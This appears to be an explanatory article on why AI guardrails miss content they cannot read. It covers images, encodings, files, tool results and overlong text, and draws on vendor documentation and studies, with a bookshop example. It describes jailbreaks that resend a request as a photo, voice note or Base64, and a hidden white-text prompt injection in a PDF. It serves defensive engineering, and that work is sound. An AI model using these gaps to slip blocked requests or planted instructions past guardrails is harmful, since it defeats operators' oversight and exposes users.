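# Unrecognised input types: how content that AI guardrails cannot read gets past them

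## What AI guardrails check, and what it means to fail open

An AI guardrail is a check outside an AI model that inspects the model's input or output and can block, alter or log it. Companies attach guardrails to chatbots and AI agents to stop requests for dangerous instructions, leaks of private data and attempts to hijack the model. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems handle safety by adding separate guard models, with one filter on the prompt and another on the response. Many guardrails contain a classifier, a trained model that scores content as harmful or harmless.

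Classifiers run on every message, so they have to use little compute. They are therefore usually smaller than the model they protect, and they often read fewer kinds of content. For example, a text classifier cannot check a photograph that the model behind it may be able to read. If the surrounding software passes the photograph along anyway, the model receives it unchecked.

### Before the model, after it and around its tools

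Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the documentation of one commercial guardrail, describes the usual order. A user sends a prompt to an application. The guardrail inspects the prompt, and the application forwards it, perhaps with parts removed, to the model. The guardrail then inspects the model's response before the user gets an answer. These steps often run in a gateway, which is software between an application and one or more models. In Databricks' gateway, input guardrails evaluate a request before the gateway forwards it, and output guardrails evaluate the response on its way back.

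An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web search or a database, and these tools add two more places where a guardrail can check content. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four "intervention points": the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The operator chooses which points to scan and for which risks. The guardrail checks a web page returned by a search tool only if the operator has turned on scanning for tool responses.

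The model's own refusals are a separate defence. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, so it can refuse them without an outside component. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports results for both defences on plain, readable text. With no guardrail, the model answered 349 of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, so its training stopped 171. With the Jev guardrail screening prompts, it answered 2.

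A user gets a refusal whether the guardrail blocks the prompt or the model declines it, so an operator who looks only at total refusals can credit a guardrail that blocks nothing. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They could do this because a guardrail block returns a fixed string and the model never receives the prompt, so each refusal comes from either the guardrail or the model. They put one text guardrail in front of two models. The guardrail produced 41 to 45% of the refusals when it received encoded attacks as text, but none when the harmful requests arrived as images.

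### A bookshop's chat service

A bookshop might run a chat service that forwards customers' typed messages, photos, PDFs and voice notes to a model. The model has access to publishers' advance summaries, so the shop uses a guardrail to block any request for a novel's ending before publication day. The guardrail reads only English text, a restriction that IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* also gives for a real product. The forbidden question ("How does the new novel end?") is harmless, but it can arrive in many forms, and describing them requires four terms.

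A modality is a kind of signal, such as text, image, audio or video. A file format is a way of packing data into a file, and the same format can hold different modalities. A PDF, for example, may hold text characters, photographs of pages, or both. An encoding is a reversible way of writing content in other symbols. In Base64, a common encoding, the word "Hello" becomes "SGVsbG8=". Software still treats this string as text, so a text guardrail will accept it without an error, whether or not the guardrail can interpret it.

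A content block is one part of a message, labelled with a type such as text or image. Anthropic's *Messages* reference defines a message's content as either a list of blocks or a plain string, which is shorthand for a single text block. AWS's *ContentBlock* page, which documents the equivalent for Amazon's cloud, lists twelve types, including text, image, document, audio, video and tool result. When a customer types "Can you answer this?" and attaches a photo of a handwritten question, the message contains a text block and an image block. The bookshop's guardrail checks the text block, which is harmless.

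### Failing open, failing closed and default deny

The system must still either let the photo through or stop it. Failing open means letting content through when the check did not or could not run, and failing closed means stopping it. Both ideas are older than AI guardrails. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as a design that falls back to a less secure state when it meets an error. According to MITRE, designers usually do this to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down, but at the least it gives administrators a false sense of security. Training Camp's *Fail Open*, a glossary entry from a training company, adds that a device that fails open permits something because it cannot decide whether to allow it.

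MITRE's definition of failing open requires an error, but the bookshop's guardrail may let a photo through without one. It checks the typed question, finds nothing wrong and returns "allowed", and the photo goes through too because nobody wrote a rule for photos. An accurate result for the photo would be "not examined", a third option beside "allowed" and "blocked". Because there may be no error, setting the guardrail to fail closed on errors would not help much here. It would stop messages whenever the classifier timed out, but it would still forward every voice note.

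Default deny does cover this case, because it refuses everything that isn't on an allowlist, an explicit list of what may pass. If the list contained only English text, the gateway would stop the photo and any new block type that the model's supplier introduced later. The shop would also lose PDFs, voice notes and all other photos, which its customers presumably like to send.

### The coverage gap as sets

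Let F be the content that the system forwards, M the content that the model can understand, and S the content that the guardrail can judge. The coverage gap is the part of F and M that lies outside S:

gap = (F ∩ M) \ S

Content outside F never gets to the model. Content outside M gets there, but the model cannot act on what it cannot make out. For the bookshop the sets work out like this:

| What the customer sends | In F? | In M? | In S? | In the gap? |
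|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, typed in English | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The question, typed in Base64 | yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| A photo of the question on paper | yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| A PDF containing the question | yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| A voice note asking the question | yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| The question in an obscure cipher | yes | no | no | no |
| A video clip asking the question | no | yes | no | no |

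The table is a simplification, because a model can partly understand an input. It may, for example, decode most of a Base64 string and garble the rest. The "yes" for Base64 is still realistic, because *Base64Bench*, a small benchmark of models' ability to encode and decode Base64, reports "pretty impressive" results.

The video clip stays out of the gap because the service refuses it, which the shop controls, but the cipher stays out only because the model isn't good enough to read it. If the supplier swaps in a better model that can read the cipher, F and S stay the same but M grows, and the cipher row changes to "yes". The gap has then widened without the shop changing any code, and testing the guardrail alone would not detect the change.

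There is evidence that M does grow in this way. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on harmless encrypted texts. The models handled some easy, common ciphers but struggled with all the medium and hard ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much worse models perform on ordinary benchmarks when the questions are placed inside an attack. Complex ciphers greatly reduced weaker models' performance, and the drop became gradually smaller as models became more capable. This evidence is indirect because the tests measure performance under a cipher and not decoding alone, but the paper names decoding ability as a strong contributor to the trend.

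S tends to lag behind, mostly for reasons of money and speed. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) notes that guard models are typically lightweight and have small, strict limits on input length. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), they also depend on fixed lists of harms and finite labelled data, which leaves coverage patchy for multilingual content. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents a family of guardrails that accept any combination of text, images, video and audio. A guardrail like that would expand S to include the bookshop's photos and voice notes.

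*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running materially faster than the model it protects can separate hostile from harmless prompts in every case. Fairoze's group then built prompts that the model can decipher but a limited filter cannot, and used them to defeat four production systems and fourteen openly available guard models. An operator who cannot enlarge S enough can still shrink F, which for voice notes requires no classifier.

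### Content that never arrives, and content that arrives unread

The photo is in the gap because it never reaches the check. The Base64 message reaches the check but is in the gap because the classifier cannot interpret it.

*0%, 45%, or 99%*, the paper on refusal shares, includes an experiment that isolates the first failure. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests as typed text, then sent the same words as plain, undisguised lettering in an image, with fixed placeholder text alongside it. The text-only guardrail WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests and 0 of the 100 images. Llama Guard 3, also text-only, blocked 81 typed requests and 0 images. A guardrail that accepts images blocked 99 in each format.

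The researchers also sent 200 harmless requests as images to check whether the text guardrails were simply bad at this task. The guardrails blocked none of those either. The paper calls them "blind, not inaccurate" because the testing software dropped each image before it called the guardrail, so the output was the same for all 300 inputs, harmful or harmless.

When a guardrail cannot read an input, whether harm results depends on the model behind it. One of two models in the experiment refused most of the requests on its own. The other, Pixtral 12B, gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the guardrail that accepts images.

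The second failure is harder to observe. When an encoded message passes, its text did reach the classifier, so a verdict of "safe" could mean either that the classifier failed to register the harmful meaning or that it registered the meaning and still let the message through. *Unread or Unenforced?* tries to distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and under 19 encodings. Alongside each verdict, they used a statistical probe fitted on plain text to look for signs of the harmful meaning in the guard's internal activations.

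On genuine ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 prompts in 100, and the probe could not establish whether either had decoded anything. The clearest result came from text interleaved with invisible characters. For 8 prompts in 100 with one guard and 7 with the other, the probe detected the harmful content but the guard still returned "safe". This shows that the information was present, but not that the guard could have used it.

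How to repair the guard depends on whether the classifier recovered the message's meaning. If it didn't, more training on verdicts will not help, because a better decision rule would still have no meaning to judge. If it did, the message was inside S and the guard made an ordinary mistake.

Guardrails also make mistakes on text they can read, both by missing unsafe prompts and by blocking safe ones. In the Jev experiment, 15 of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test set built to expose needless refusals, got past the guardrail and received answers. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250, and the guardrail accounted for 24 of the 27. Changing the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

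Some of these errors are unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The proof does not give an error rate, and it does not excuse a guardrail that lets through content it cannot read. Developers can use ordinary engineering to send a photo to a component that reads photos, or to refuse it.

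### The hostile user and the planted document

Two kinds of people have a reason to exploit the gap, and the first is the user. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what it is meant to refuse. In the bookshop example, a customer who wants the ending early can try typing the request, then sending it as a photo, then as a voice note, to see which one gets an answer.

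The model's trained refusals may not protect the shop here. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks that use an encoding or a less common language that the model can understand but its safety training did not cover. The same disguise may also get past the guardrail. NIST warns that the failures of detection systems can be correlated with those of the models they monitor, so the two defences are less independent than they look.

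The other attacker hides instructions in content that the model will process, without using the chat. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows the instructions as if they came from its user or operator. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The attacker only needs to control a document, web page or other resource that the model will read. Microsoft (2025) says the technique is among the most widely used in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

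Suppose a publisher's PDF catalogue contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling the model to recommend only that publisher's books. A customer attaches the catalogue and asks for something good to read on holiday. The guardrail checks the typed request, which is harmless, but the instruction is in a separate document block. The customer gets bad advice despite having done nothing wrong. For this reason, Microsoft's Prompt Shields treats hostile prompts and planted instructions as separate attacks. It scans the user's input for both, and tool responses for planted instructions.

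## How content is routed around the check

A guardrail often doesn't receive a message as the customer sent it. The gateway prepares an extract, and the guardrail judges the extract. In the bookshop's chat service, a message might go through five steps:

1. The gateway identifies the route (the address that the application called, such as one for chat or one for file uploads) and the call type (the gateway's internal name for the kind of request).
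2. It lists the content blocks in the message.
3. It extracts whatever the guardrail can take, usually text.
4. It sends the extract to the guardrail.
5. If the guardrail returns "allowed", the gateway forwards the original message to the model.

Because step 5 forwards the original, the model also receives everything that step 3 left out.

### A branch with no rule for photos

In pseudocode, a gateway with a text-only guardrail might look like this:

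```
function handle(request):
    if request.call_type == "chat":
        extract = []
        for block in request.latest_message:
            if block.type == "text":
                add block.text to extract
        if guardrail.check(extract) == "blocked":
            return refusal
    return model.answer(request)
```

A customer might type "Can you answer this?" and attach a photo of the forbidden question. The loop adds the typed words to the extract but skips the photo because its type isn't "text". The guardrail returns "allowed", and the last line sends the whole request, including the photo, to the model. No line raises an error, so failing closed on errors would not block the request.

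The outer `if` can fail open in the same way. If the call type is anything other than "chat", the program skips to the last line, so even typed text reaches the model unchecked.

Both holes have short fixes. The programmer could give each of the two type tests an `else` that returns a refusal, which is default deny, or change the last line to send the model only the extract. Either way, the shop could no longer send photos to the model. The original code is easy to write and works perfectly in a demonstration with typed questions, which is probably why real products contain versions of it.

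### A call type that never matched

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, runs safety checks as "hooks", functions that the gateway calls at fixed points in a request. In April 2026 a user of the vulnerability database VulDB reported that two of these hooks, one meant to look for banned keywords and the other to send text to Microsoft's Azure content safety service, did nothing. According to Eric-c (2026), in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, both hooks scanned a request only if its call type was "completion", but normal chat requests had the call type "acompletion", so the hooks exited without scanning them. The report's steps to reproduce the fault are to add "bannedword" to the list of banned words and send it in an ordinary request, which the model then answers.

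The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), lists versions 1.82.0 to 1.82.5 as affected. It names no fixed version and links to no advisory from BerriAI, though it notes that the vendor was notified early. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797 litellm* (2026), which rates the severity as low, also had a blank "Fixed In Version" field in June 2026. The account of the defect therefore relies mainly on one reporter.

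LiteLLM's code makes the report plausible. A mirrored copy of its Azure hook contains the comparison with "completion". An older copy of LiteLLM has a function that converts "acompletion" to "completion" for checks that run before the model. The two hooks would have worked while that conversion was in place, and a later change to it would explain why the safety check stopped running.

### Routes and models outside the check

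An omission can also be deliberate. Cloudflare's gateway decides what to check by the type of model. It evaluates both prompts and responses for a text model, but only prompts for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that contain nothing to moderate. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, the gateway also evaluates only the prompt when it cannot determine a model's type, so the response bypasses the guardrail. This default is permissive, because an unknown model may well produce text. If the bookshop connected a new model that Cloudflare didn't recognise, the guardrail would check the customer's question but not an answer that gave away the ending.

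According to its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*, the AISIX gateway from the company API7 does not apply guardrails to its Files routes, which applications use to upload, list, retrieve, delete and download files. Even if an operator attaches a guardrail that fails closed, the gateway forwards uploaded files unchanged, and the telemetry does not show that they went unchecked. The fail-open setting has no effect here because it only covers checks that cannot finish, and no check is started. AISIX does scan the requests that set up batch and fine-tuning jobs, which arrive as structured text. The documentation advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

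Live conversations divide in a similar way. AISIX checks text frames but relays binary frames, which can carry audio, without looking at their content.

Which guardrails run also depends on the model name in the request. An AISIX operator can attach a guardrail to one model and then put that model in a group from which the gateway chooses. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, a request addressed to the group runs only the group's own model-level guardrails, even if the gateway then picks the guarded model. A guardrail on the wildcard "openai/*" covers every OpenAI model that the wildcard entry serves. If an administrator later adds a separate entry for one of those models, perhaps just to tidy the list, requests for that model no longer match the wildcard, so the guardrail doesn't run on them.

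### What the gateway extracts

Databricks' Unity AI Gateway sends the text of the last user message to an evaluator, a language model that applies the policy. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* lists what the gateway does not send: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), earlier turns, tool-call payloads, image and audio data, and reasoning blocks. If a message contains several kinds of block, the gateway extracts only the text. For requests in the format of Google's Gemini models, the documentation specifies that the gateway extracts the first part of the last user message, so it would apparently skip text in a second part.

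The evaluator can be any endpoint on the gateway that serves a supported chat interface. Even a model that reads photos very well would never receive one, because the extraction code here sets the limit on S, the content that the guardrail can judge.

The Databricks gateway fails closed on errors, blocking the request if the evaluator times out, fails or returns something unreadable. That protects the text the gateway extracts, but the bookshop customer's photo causes no error and so doesn't trigger the block.

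Extraction can also lose text that the guardrail could have read. In the mirrored code, LiteLLM's Azure hook scans a message only if its content is a plain string, but an application that attaches a photo has to send the content as a list of blocks. The hook would then skip the whole message, including the typed words, even if the call type had matched.

### An extract that nobody sends, and an original that goes through

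A gateway can prepare the right content and still never call the check. LiteLLM's prompt-injection detector had an option to check requests with a second model, but operators who turned it on got no results from that model. xr843 (2026) explained the cause in *fix(security): fix prompt injection detection*, which proposed a repair. The gateway called this kind of hook only on objects of one software class, and the detector belonged to another. An automated review of the proposal found that the repair would create a new vulnerability, because requests carrying a flag that disables global guardrails would now skip the detector's other check as well.

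LiteLLM's *In-memory Prompt Injection Detection* now describes both checks as running on all of LiteLLM's unified endpoints, including chat, embeddings and moderation. The checks also scan tool outputs and text attachments. By default, the gateway rejects a request containing audio, video or a file that the detector cannot scan.

A configuration mistake used to have much the same effect on custom hooks. Some operators registered a hook's class instead of the required instance, and older versions of the LiteLLM gateway accepted the entry and served traffic without ever running the hook. LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* warns of this mistake, and the gateway has refused to load such a configuration since *v1.98.0*.

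At the last step, forwarding, an operator may intentionally send the model more than the guardrail checks. AISIX lets an operator limit a guardrail to the messages after the model's last reply, excluding system messages, while older messages still go to the model. Databricks can replace a customer's email address with a placeholder before the model receives the text, but it rewrites only the fields that the gateway extracts, so the model still receives the address if it also appears in an attached photo.

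### Amazon Bedrock: twelve block types and a wrapper for two

Bedrock is Amazon's service for running models from several suppliers, and Converse is its common chat interface. AWS's command-line reference, *converse*, lists all twelve content block types. Besides text, media, documents and tool results, they include tool use, guard content, cache point, reasoning, citations and search result. Developers use guard content (`guardContent` in code) to wrap material that they want the guardrail to assess. According to AWS's *GuardrailConverseContentBlock*, the wrapper can hold only text or an image.

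Comparing twelve with two somewhat overstates the gap, because the twelve include the wrapper itself and the cache point, which contains no message and only marks earlier work for reuse. The wrapper is also optional. AWS says that if a request doesn't include one, the guardrail assesses "the entire message".

"Entire" has exceptions, however. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives a table of what the guardrail evaluates when a model uses tools:

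| Content | Field | Evaluated? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results that the application returns | `toolResult` | no |
| Tool definitions that the application sends | `toolSpec.description`, `.inputSchema` | no |
| Arguments that the model writes for a tool call | `toolUse.input` | no |
| Input prompts, system prompts and model responses | `text`, `guardContent` | yes |

The exclusions apply to every filter, including the one for prompt attacks. If the bookshop's model searches the web and finds a page with a planted instruction, the page comes back as a tool result, so the guardrail does not evaluate it. AWS allows a tool result to hold structured data, text, images, documents, video or search results.

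Content can also leave the model through the arguments for a tool call. If the shop gave its model a tool for sending email, the model could write the novel's ending into the body of an email, and the guardrail would not check it. The guardrail would check the same text in an ordinary reply, because that counts as a model response.

The `guardContent` wrapper can reduce coverage further, because once a developer wraps one block anywhere in the messages, the guardrail evaluates only wrapped content. AWS presents this as a way to assess only the latest message in a conversation. Its example wraps only the new request for heavy metal, not the old request for pop songs.

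If the bookshop's developer wraps the customer's typed question, perhaps to make sure that the guardrail reads it, the guardrail will skip the photo beside it. The developer can wrap the photo too, but only if the application sends the image data itself rather than a storage link. The wrapper does not accept PDFs, voice notes or videos, so under the rule as AWS states it, the guardrail will always skip those attachments when the text is wrapped.

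The guide is inconsistent about this, though. It says the guardrail skips unwrapped blocks "entirely", then gives an example in which a filter for the word "background" still evaluates an unwrapped sentence. Its table also lists system prompts as evaluated, but the text further down says the guardrail assesses a system prompt only if the developer wraps it.

It is unclear whether the guardrail checks documents, audio and video when there is no wrapper. The guide states that the guardrail then investigates "everything" in the messages, which suggests that it does. But tool results are also part of a message, and the guardrail doesn't evaluate those. The table's only "yes" row names text and guard content, which, read strictly, excludes documents, audio, video and even an unwrapped photo. AWS does not say which reading is right, so an operator would have to test this.

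The question is more pressing for documents. According to the command-line reference, AWS requires a text block alongside every document, so the guardrail always has some text to approve, whether or not it reads the PDF. AWS also warns there that the model might interpret a document's name as instructions, and recommends a neutral one. The guide's table doesn't mention the name field.

### Why the gaps arise

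Interfaces add support for new content types and models faster than guardrails do, partly because each new type requires work in several places. If a gateway accepts ten content types and offers five guardrails, somebody has to decide how to handle fifty combinations, and an eleventh type adds five more. The model's supplier can add that type without consulting anyone who maintains a guardrail, and the feature will appear to work before anyone has made any of those five decisions.

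LiteLLM's v1.101.0rc1 release, which adds 411 models and six endpoints, gives some idea of the pace. Most of the models come from bulk catalogue imports and most of the endpoints handle administration, so the totals overstate the problem. But some of the new models accept audio, video and PDFs. A company that switches to one of them enlarges M, the content that its model can understand, by changing a name in a configuration file.

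The checks often improve one integration at a time. In the same release, LiteLLM changed its integration with Google's Model Armor to refuse, by default, streamed chat responses that the gateway can't assemble. Previously, it released them unscanned. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), which collects the project's announcements, lists another fix on 4 December 2026. The integration with Presidio, a tool for finding personal data, now scans the arguments of earlier tool calls. That development release also returns an error for any unknown type of chat content, including types that don't exist yet.

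Other gaps exist because checking everything takes time and money. A chat application usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the guardrail reads every customer message each time, a conversation with 20 customer messages requires 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 readings, compared with 20 if it reads only the newest. Databricks bills for the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used by each guardrail call and allows up to 30 seconds per call. It says it evaluates a single message to keep inputs "bounded and performant", and accepts that the guardrail will therefore miss attacks that build up over several messages.

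Selective checking also prevents false alarms from repeating. *Guardrail Behavior* describes coding tools that resend their full history with each request. If one old message matches a rule, perhaps because it contains something that looks like a password, the guardrail blocks every later request in the session, even harmless ones. Checking only the latest turn solves this and is a reasonable choice for an operator with angry users.

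The saving depends on the older messages having gone through the same check when they were new. That isn't true if the operator added the guardrail partway through the conversation, or if the application lets users edit the history before sending it. Coverage can also shrink between versions. AISIX used to scan some of the model's reasoning incidentally, on three kinds of route, but no longer does. A response that the guardrail once blocked for a forbidden term in the reasoning now goes through if the term doesn't appear in the visible answer.

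## What a guardrail reports when it has not looked

To report accurately, a guardrail needs the result "not examined" as well as "allowed" and "blocked". Software often stores the result in a true-or-false field such as `flagged`, which has room for only two of the three. If the guardrail never examined a photo, it flagged nothing, so the software records "false", as it does for harmless text.

Suppose the bookshop's service handles 1,000 messages in a week, made up of 850 typed questions and 150 photos without text. The guardrail blocks 10 of the questions, clears the other 840 and doesn't check the photos. The log shows 10 flagged messages and 990 unflagged ones, so a manager would probably conclude that the guardrail had cleared 990. The manager can't tell from the flags that 150 messages went unchecked, because the photos have the same entry as the harmless questions.

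### Combining several filters

Commercial guardrails often run several filters on the same message, perhaps one for hate speech and another for prompt injection, and combine the findings into one result. A simple rule is to block the message if any filter finds a match and otherwise allow it. Under this rule, a filter that skipped the message is treated the same as one that checked it and found nothing.

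A three-result rule also blocks the message if any filter finds a match. If there is no match but at least one filter skipped the message, the result is "not examined". The result is "allowed" only if every filter ran and found nothing. For two filters, the rules compare like this:

| One filter | The other filter | Two-result rule | Three-result rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | blocked | blocked |
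| match | no match | blocked | blocked |
| match | skipped | blocked | blocked |
| no match | no match | allowed | allowed |
| no match | skipped | **allowed** | **not examined** |
| skipped | skipped | **allowed** | **not examined** |

Databases already treat missing values this way. SQL, the standard database language, evaluates "false or unknown" as "unknown" and "true or unknown" as "true".

The two rules agree whenever a filter finds a match, so an operator who tests a guardrail only with text that it catches will never discover which rule the software uses. The rules differ when no filter finds a match and at least one skipped the input. For n filters, this covers 2ⁿ − 1 of the 3ⁿ possible combinations of results, or 31 of 243 for five filters. These counts do not measure how often the combinations occur.

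Even the three-result rule loses some detail, because "not examined" could mean that every filter skipped the message or that one out of five did. That difference may matter a lot to an operator, so the software should also keep each filter's own result. It still has to forward or refuse the message, and refusing everything unexamined creates problems of its own.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

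OpenAI's free moderation endpoint scores content in 13 categories of harm. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the service, the current model accepts text and images but does not classify audio, and the model's reference page, *omni-moderation*, lists audio and video as "Not supported". If a customer sends the bookshop a voice note, the endpoint cannot score it, so the shop's own software has to record that nothing checked the recording.

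The endpoint accepts images but scores them in only six categories: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. The other seven categories are text-only and cover harassment, hate and illicit advice, each with a more serious variant, and sexual content involving minors. For that last category, OpenAI has a separate image classifier, which only approved organisations can use. According to the guide, an image sent without text scores 0 in all seven text-only categories.

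A customer might photograph a handwritten note that insults one of the booksellers. If the customer had typed the insult, the endpoint would have checked it for harassment. The photo would probably get a 0 for harassment, and a typed thank-you message would also score close to 0.

These two low scores mean different things. The classifier read the thank-you message and found no harassment in it. It did not assess the photo for harassment, so the photo would score 0 whatever the note in it said. That score therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the note is abusive.

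The endpoint does supply the information needed to tell them apart. A field called `category_applied_input_types` lists, for each category, the types of input that the score applies to. For the typed message, the entry for harassment should contain "text". For the photo alone, it should be an empty list. The guide prints a complete response for a single frame from a war film, which includes these four entries:

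| Category | Score | Score applies to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| violence | 0.860 | image | examined, flagged |
| self-harm | 0.00112 | image | examined, not flagged |
| harassment | 0.00116 | nothing | **not examined** |
| sexual | 0.00000023 | image | examined, not flagged |

The harassment score and six others should be 0, but none of them is exactly 0, so a program that searched for zeros to find the unexamined categories would miss all seven in this example. A threshold would not work either, because the self-harm score, which is a real judgement of the image, is almost the same as the harassment score, which is not. The guide does not explain the small non-zero numbers, so the empty list is the sign to rely on.

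A developer can easily overlook that list. The guide recommends starting with `flagged` and then inspecting the categories and scores, but that advice doesn't mention the input types. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference, defines `flagged` as whether any category is flagged. For an image sent alone, "false" therefore means the classifier found nothing in six categories, although the response lists 13.

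Looking for empty lists is not quite enough when a message has several parts. If the customer types "Please pass this on" and attaches the photo of the insult, the harassment entry should contain "text", the only value that the reference allows for that category. The list is no longer empty, but the endpoint still hasn't assessed the photo for harassment. The program has to compare what it sent with what the score covers:

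unexamined types = types sent \ types the score applies to

Here that gives {text, image} \ {text} = {image}. A program could instead contain a fixed list of the seven text-only categories, but the list might go out of date because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model.

OpenAI reports failures more clearly. A developer can request moderation scores in the same request that generates an answer, and if the moderation step can't finish, the response contains an error in place of the scores. OpenAI's sample code stops if it receives this error or if the moderation results are missing. But an unsupported category doesn't trigger an error, because the moderation step did finish.

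### Model Armor's result fields

Google's Model Armor has an explicit name for the third result, `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, which a filter returns when it did not run. A filter that ran returns `EXECUTION_SUCCESS`. Each filter also reports whether it found something, as `MATCH_FOUND` or `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. A sample response in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* shows both values for five filters, which check for child sexual abuse material, malicious links, harmful content (the "responsible AI" filter), prompt injection and jailbreaks, and sensitive data such as credit card numbers.

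The overall match result has only two values. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, `NO_MATCH_FOUND` means that no filter matched, or that the "input passed all filters." A separate field, `invocationResult`, shows whether filters were skipped. It is `SUCCESS` if every filter ran, `PARTIAL` if some were skipped or failed, and `FAILURE` if all were skipped or failed. Read literally, the definition of `NO_MATCH_FOUND` means that an input has "passed all filters" even if every filter skipped it.

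A gateway can tell the three results apart by reading both fields. `NO_MATCH_FOUND` means "allowed" when it comes with `SUCCESS`, but "not examined" when it comes with `PARTIAL` or `FAILURE`. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, similarly describes partial, failed and skipped checks as "indeterminate rather than clean".

Operators may also be able to discard this information on purpose. Google Cloud's *TemplateMetadata* lists a setting, `ignore_partial_invocation_failures`, which specifies that partial failures "should be ignored" when it is on. This seems to offer the two-result rule as an option, though the description is too short to show exactly what changes.

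### What makes Model Armor skip content

Size is one reason for a skip. Google Cloud currently sets these limits:

| Content | Limit | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and images | 4 MB | Model Armor skips the scan |
| Text, for prompt injection, responsible AI and child abuse material | 65,536 tokens | the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` unless it finds a match |
| Text, for sensitive data | about 130,000 tokens (0.5 MB) | the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` unless it finds a match |
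| Links | first 256 | Model Armor does not scan the rest |

An ordinary phone photo can be larger than 4 MB. Google equates 65,536 tokens with about 262,000 characters, or roughly 44,000 English words, which is shorter than most novels. If a publisher sent the bookshop a full manuscript as text, an instruction planted in the last chapter would probably fall past the limit.

The word "skipped" is slightly misleading for long text. A filter that finds a match in an overlong message still returns `MATCH_FOUND`, so it evidently reads part of the message. For such a message, `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` means that the filter found nothing in the part it read and did not check the rest. Server errors and permission problems can produce the same state, so each result can include an explanatory message, such as "Detection skipped as token limit exceeded."

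This reporting may not cover links. Google's rule for returning `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` depends on the token limit, which does not apply to the link filter. If a message contained 300 links, the filter would scan 256 of them and might then return `NO_MATCH_FOUND` without indicating that it had skipped 44. The documentation doesn't specify which result the filter would return.

A newer Model Armor feature can cause a filter to report a match as a skip. Since September 2026 operators have been able to preview exclusion rules, which are lists of words or patterns for suppressing false alarms. Model Armor applies these rules only to about the first 130,000 tokens. If the text is longer and a filter finds a match that no exclusion covers, the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, apparently because Model Armor can't check the exclusions against the full text. Google describes this as a safety measure,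 which makes sense if the gateway blocks skipped content. But a gateway that blocks only on `MATCH_FOUND` will forward the message even though a filter found a match.

### From silent loss of accuracy to an explicit skip

Model Armor did not always report long messages in this way. In June 2025 Google Cloud told developers that if a text exceeded a filter's limit, "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". The documented limit for detecting prompt injection was 2,000 tokens, or about 1,300 English words. An application could submit a 5,000-word document and get a normal-looking result, even though the filter could not check all of it properly.

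Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record how this changed:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | The prompt-injection limit rises to 10,000 tokens, and filters start to return an explicit skipped result for overlong text in which they find nothing |
| 27 September 2025 | Model Armor starts to skip files and text over 4 MB |
| 27 February 2026 | A mismatch between the stated and detected language no longer causes a skip |
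| 25 August 2026 | The limit for prompt injection, responsible AI and child abuse material becomes 65,536 tokens |

The name for a skipped result changed from `SKIP_DETECTION` in the July 2025 notes to `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` in later documentation. An earlier version of Google Cloud's limits page shows the new name alongside the old limit of 10,000 tokens for the three filters.

The explicit "skipped" result is arguably a bigger improvement than the higher limit. Raising the limit from 10,000 to 65,536 tokens makes fewer messages too long, but some still will be, and the skipped result lets the application identify them. This helps only if the application checks for that result, and a developer who wrote an integration from the June 2025 documentation had no reason to add that check.

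The language change removed an avoidable cause of skips. An application can tell Model Armor what language a message is in. Previously, Model Armor also detected the language itself and skipped the check if the two disagreed, so a message with the wrong label went unchecked. It now uses the stated language without running its own detection. A wrong label might still make the check less accurate, and no skip would reveal the problem.

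For long text, developers can also use a streaming mode, which has no overall token limit. The application sends the text in chunks, and Model Armor checks each one as it arrives. Each chunk must still be under the filter's limit, and the mode doesn't accept files or images. A filter that reads one chunk at a time could presumably miss an instruction split between two chunks.

### When Google's platform cannot reach the guardrail

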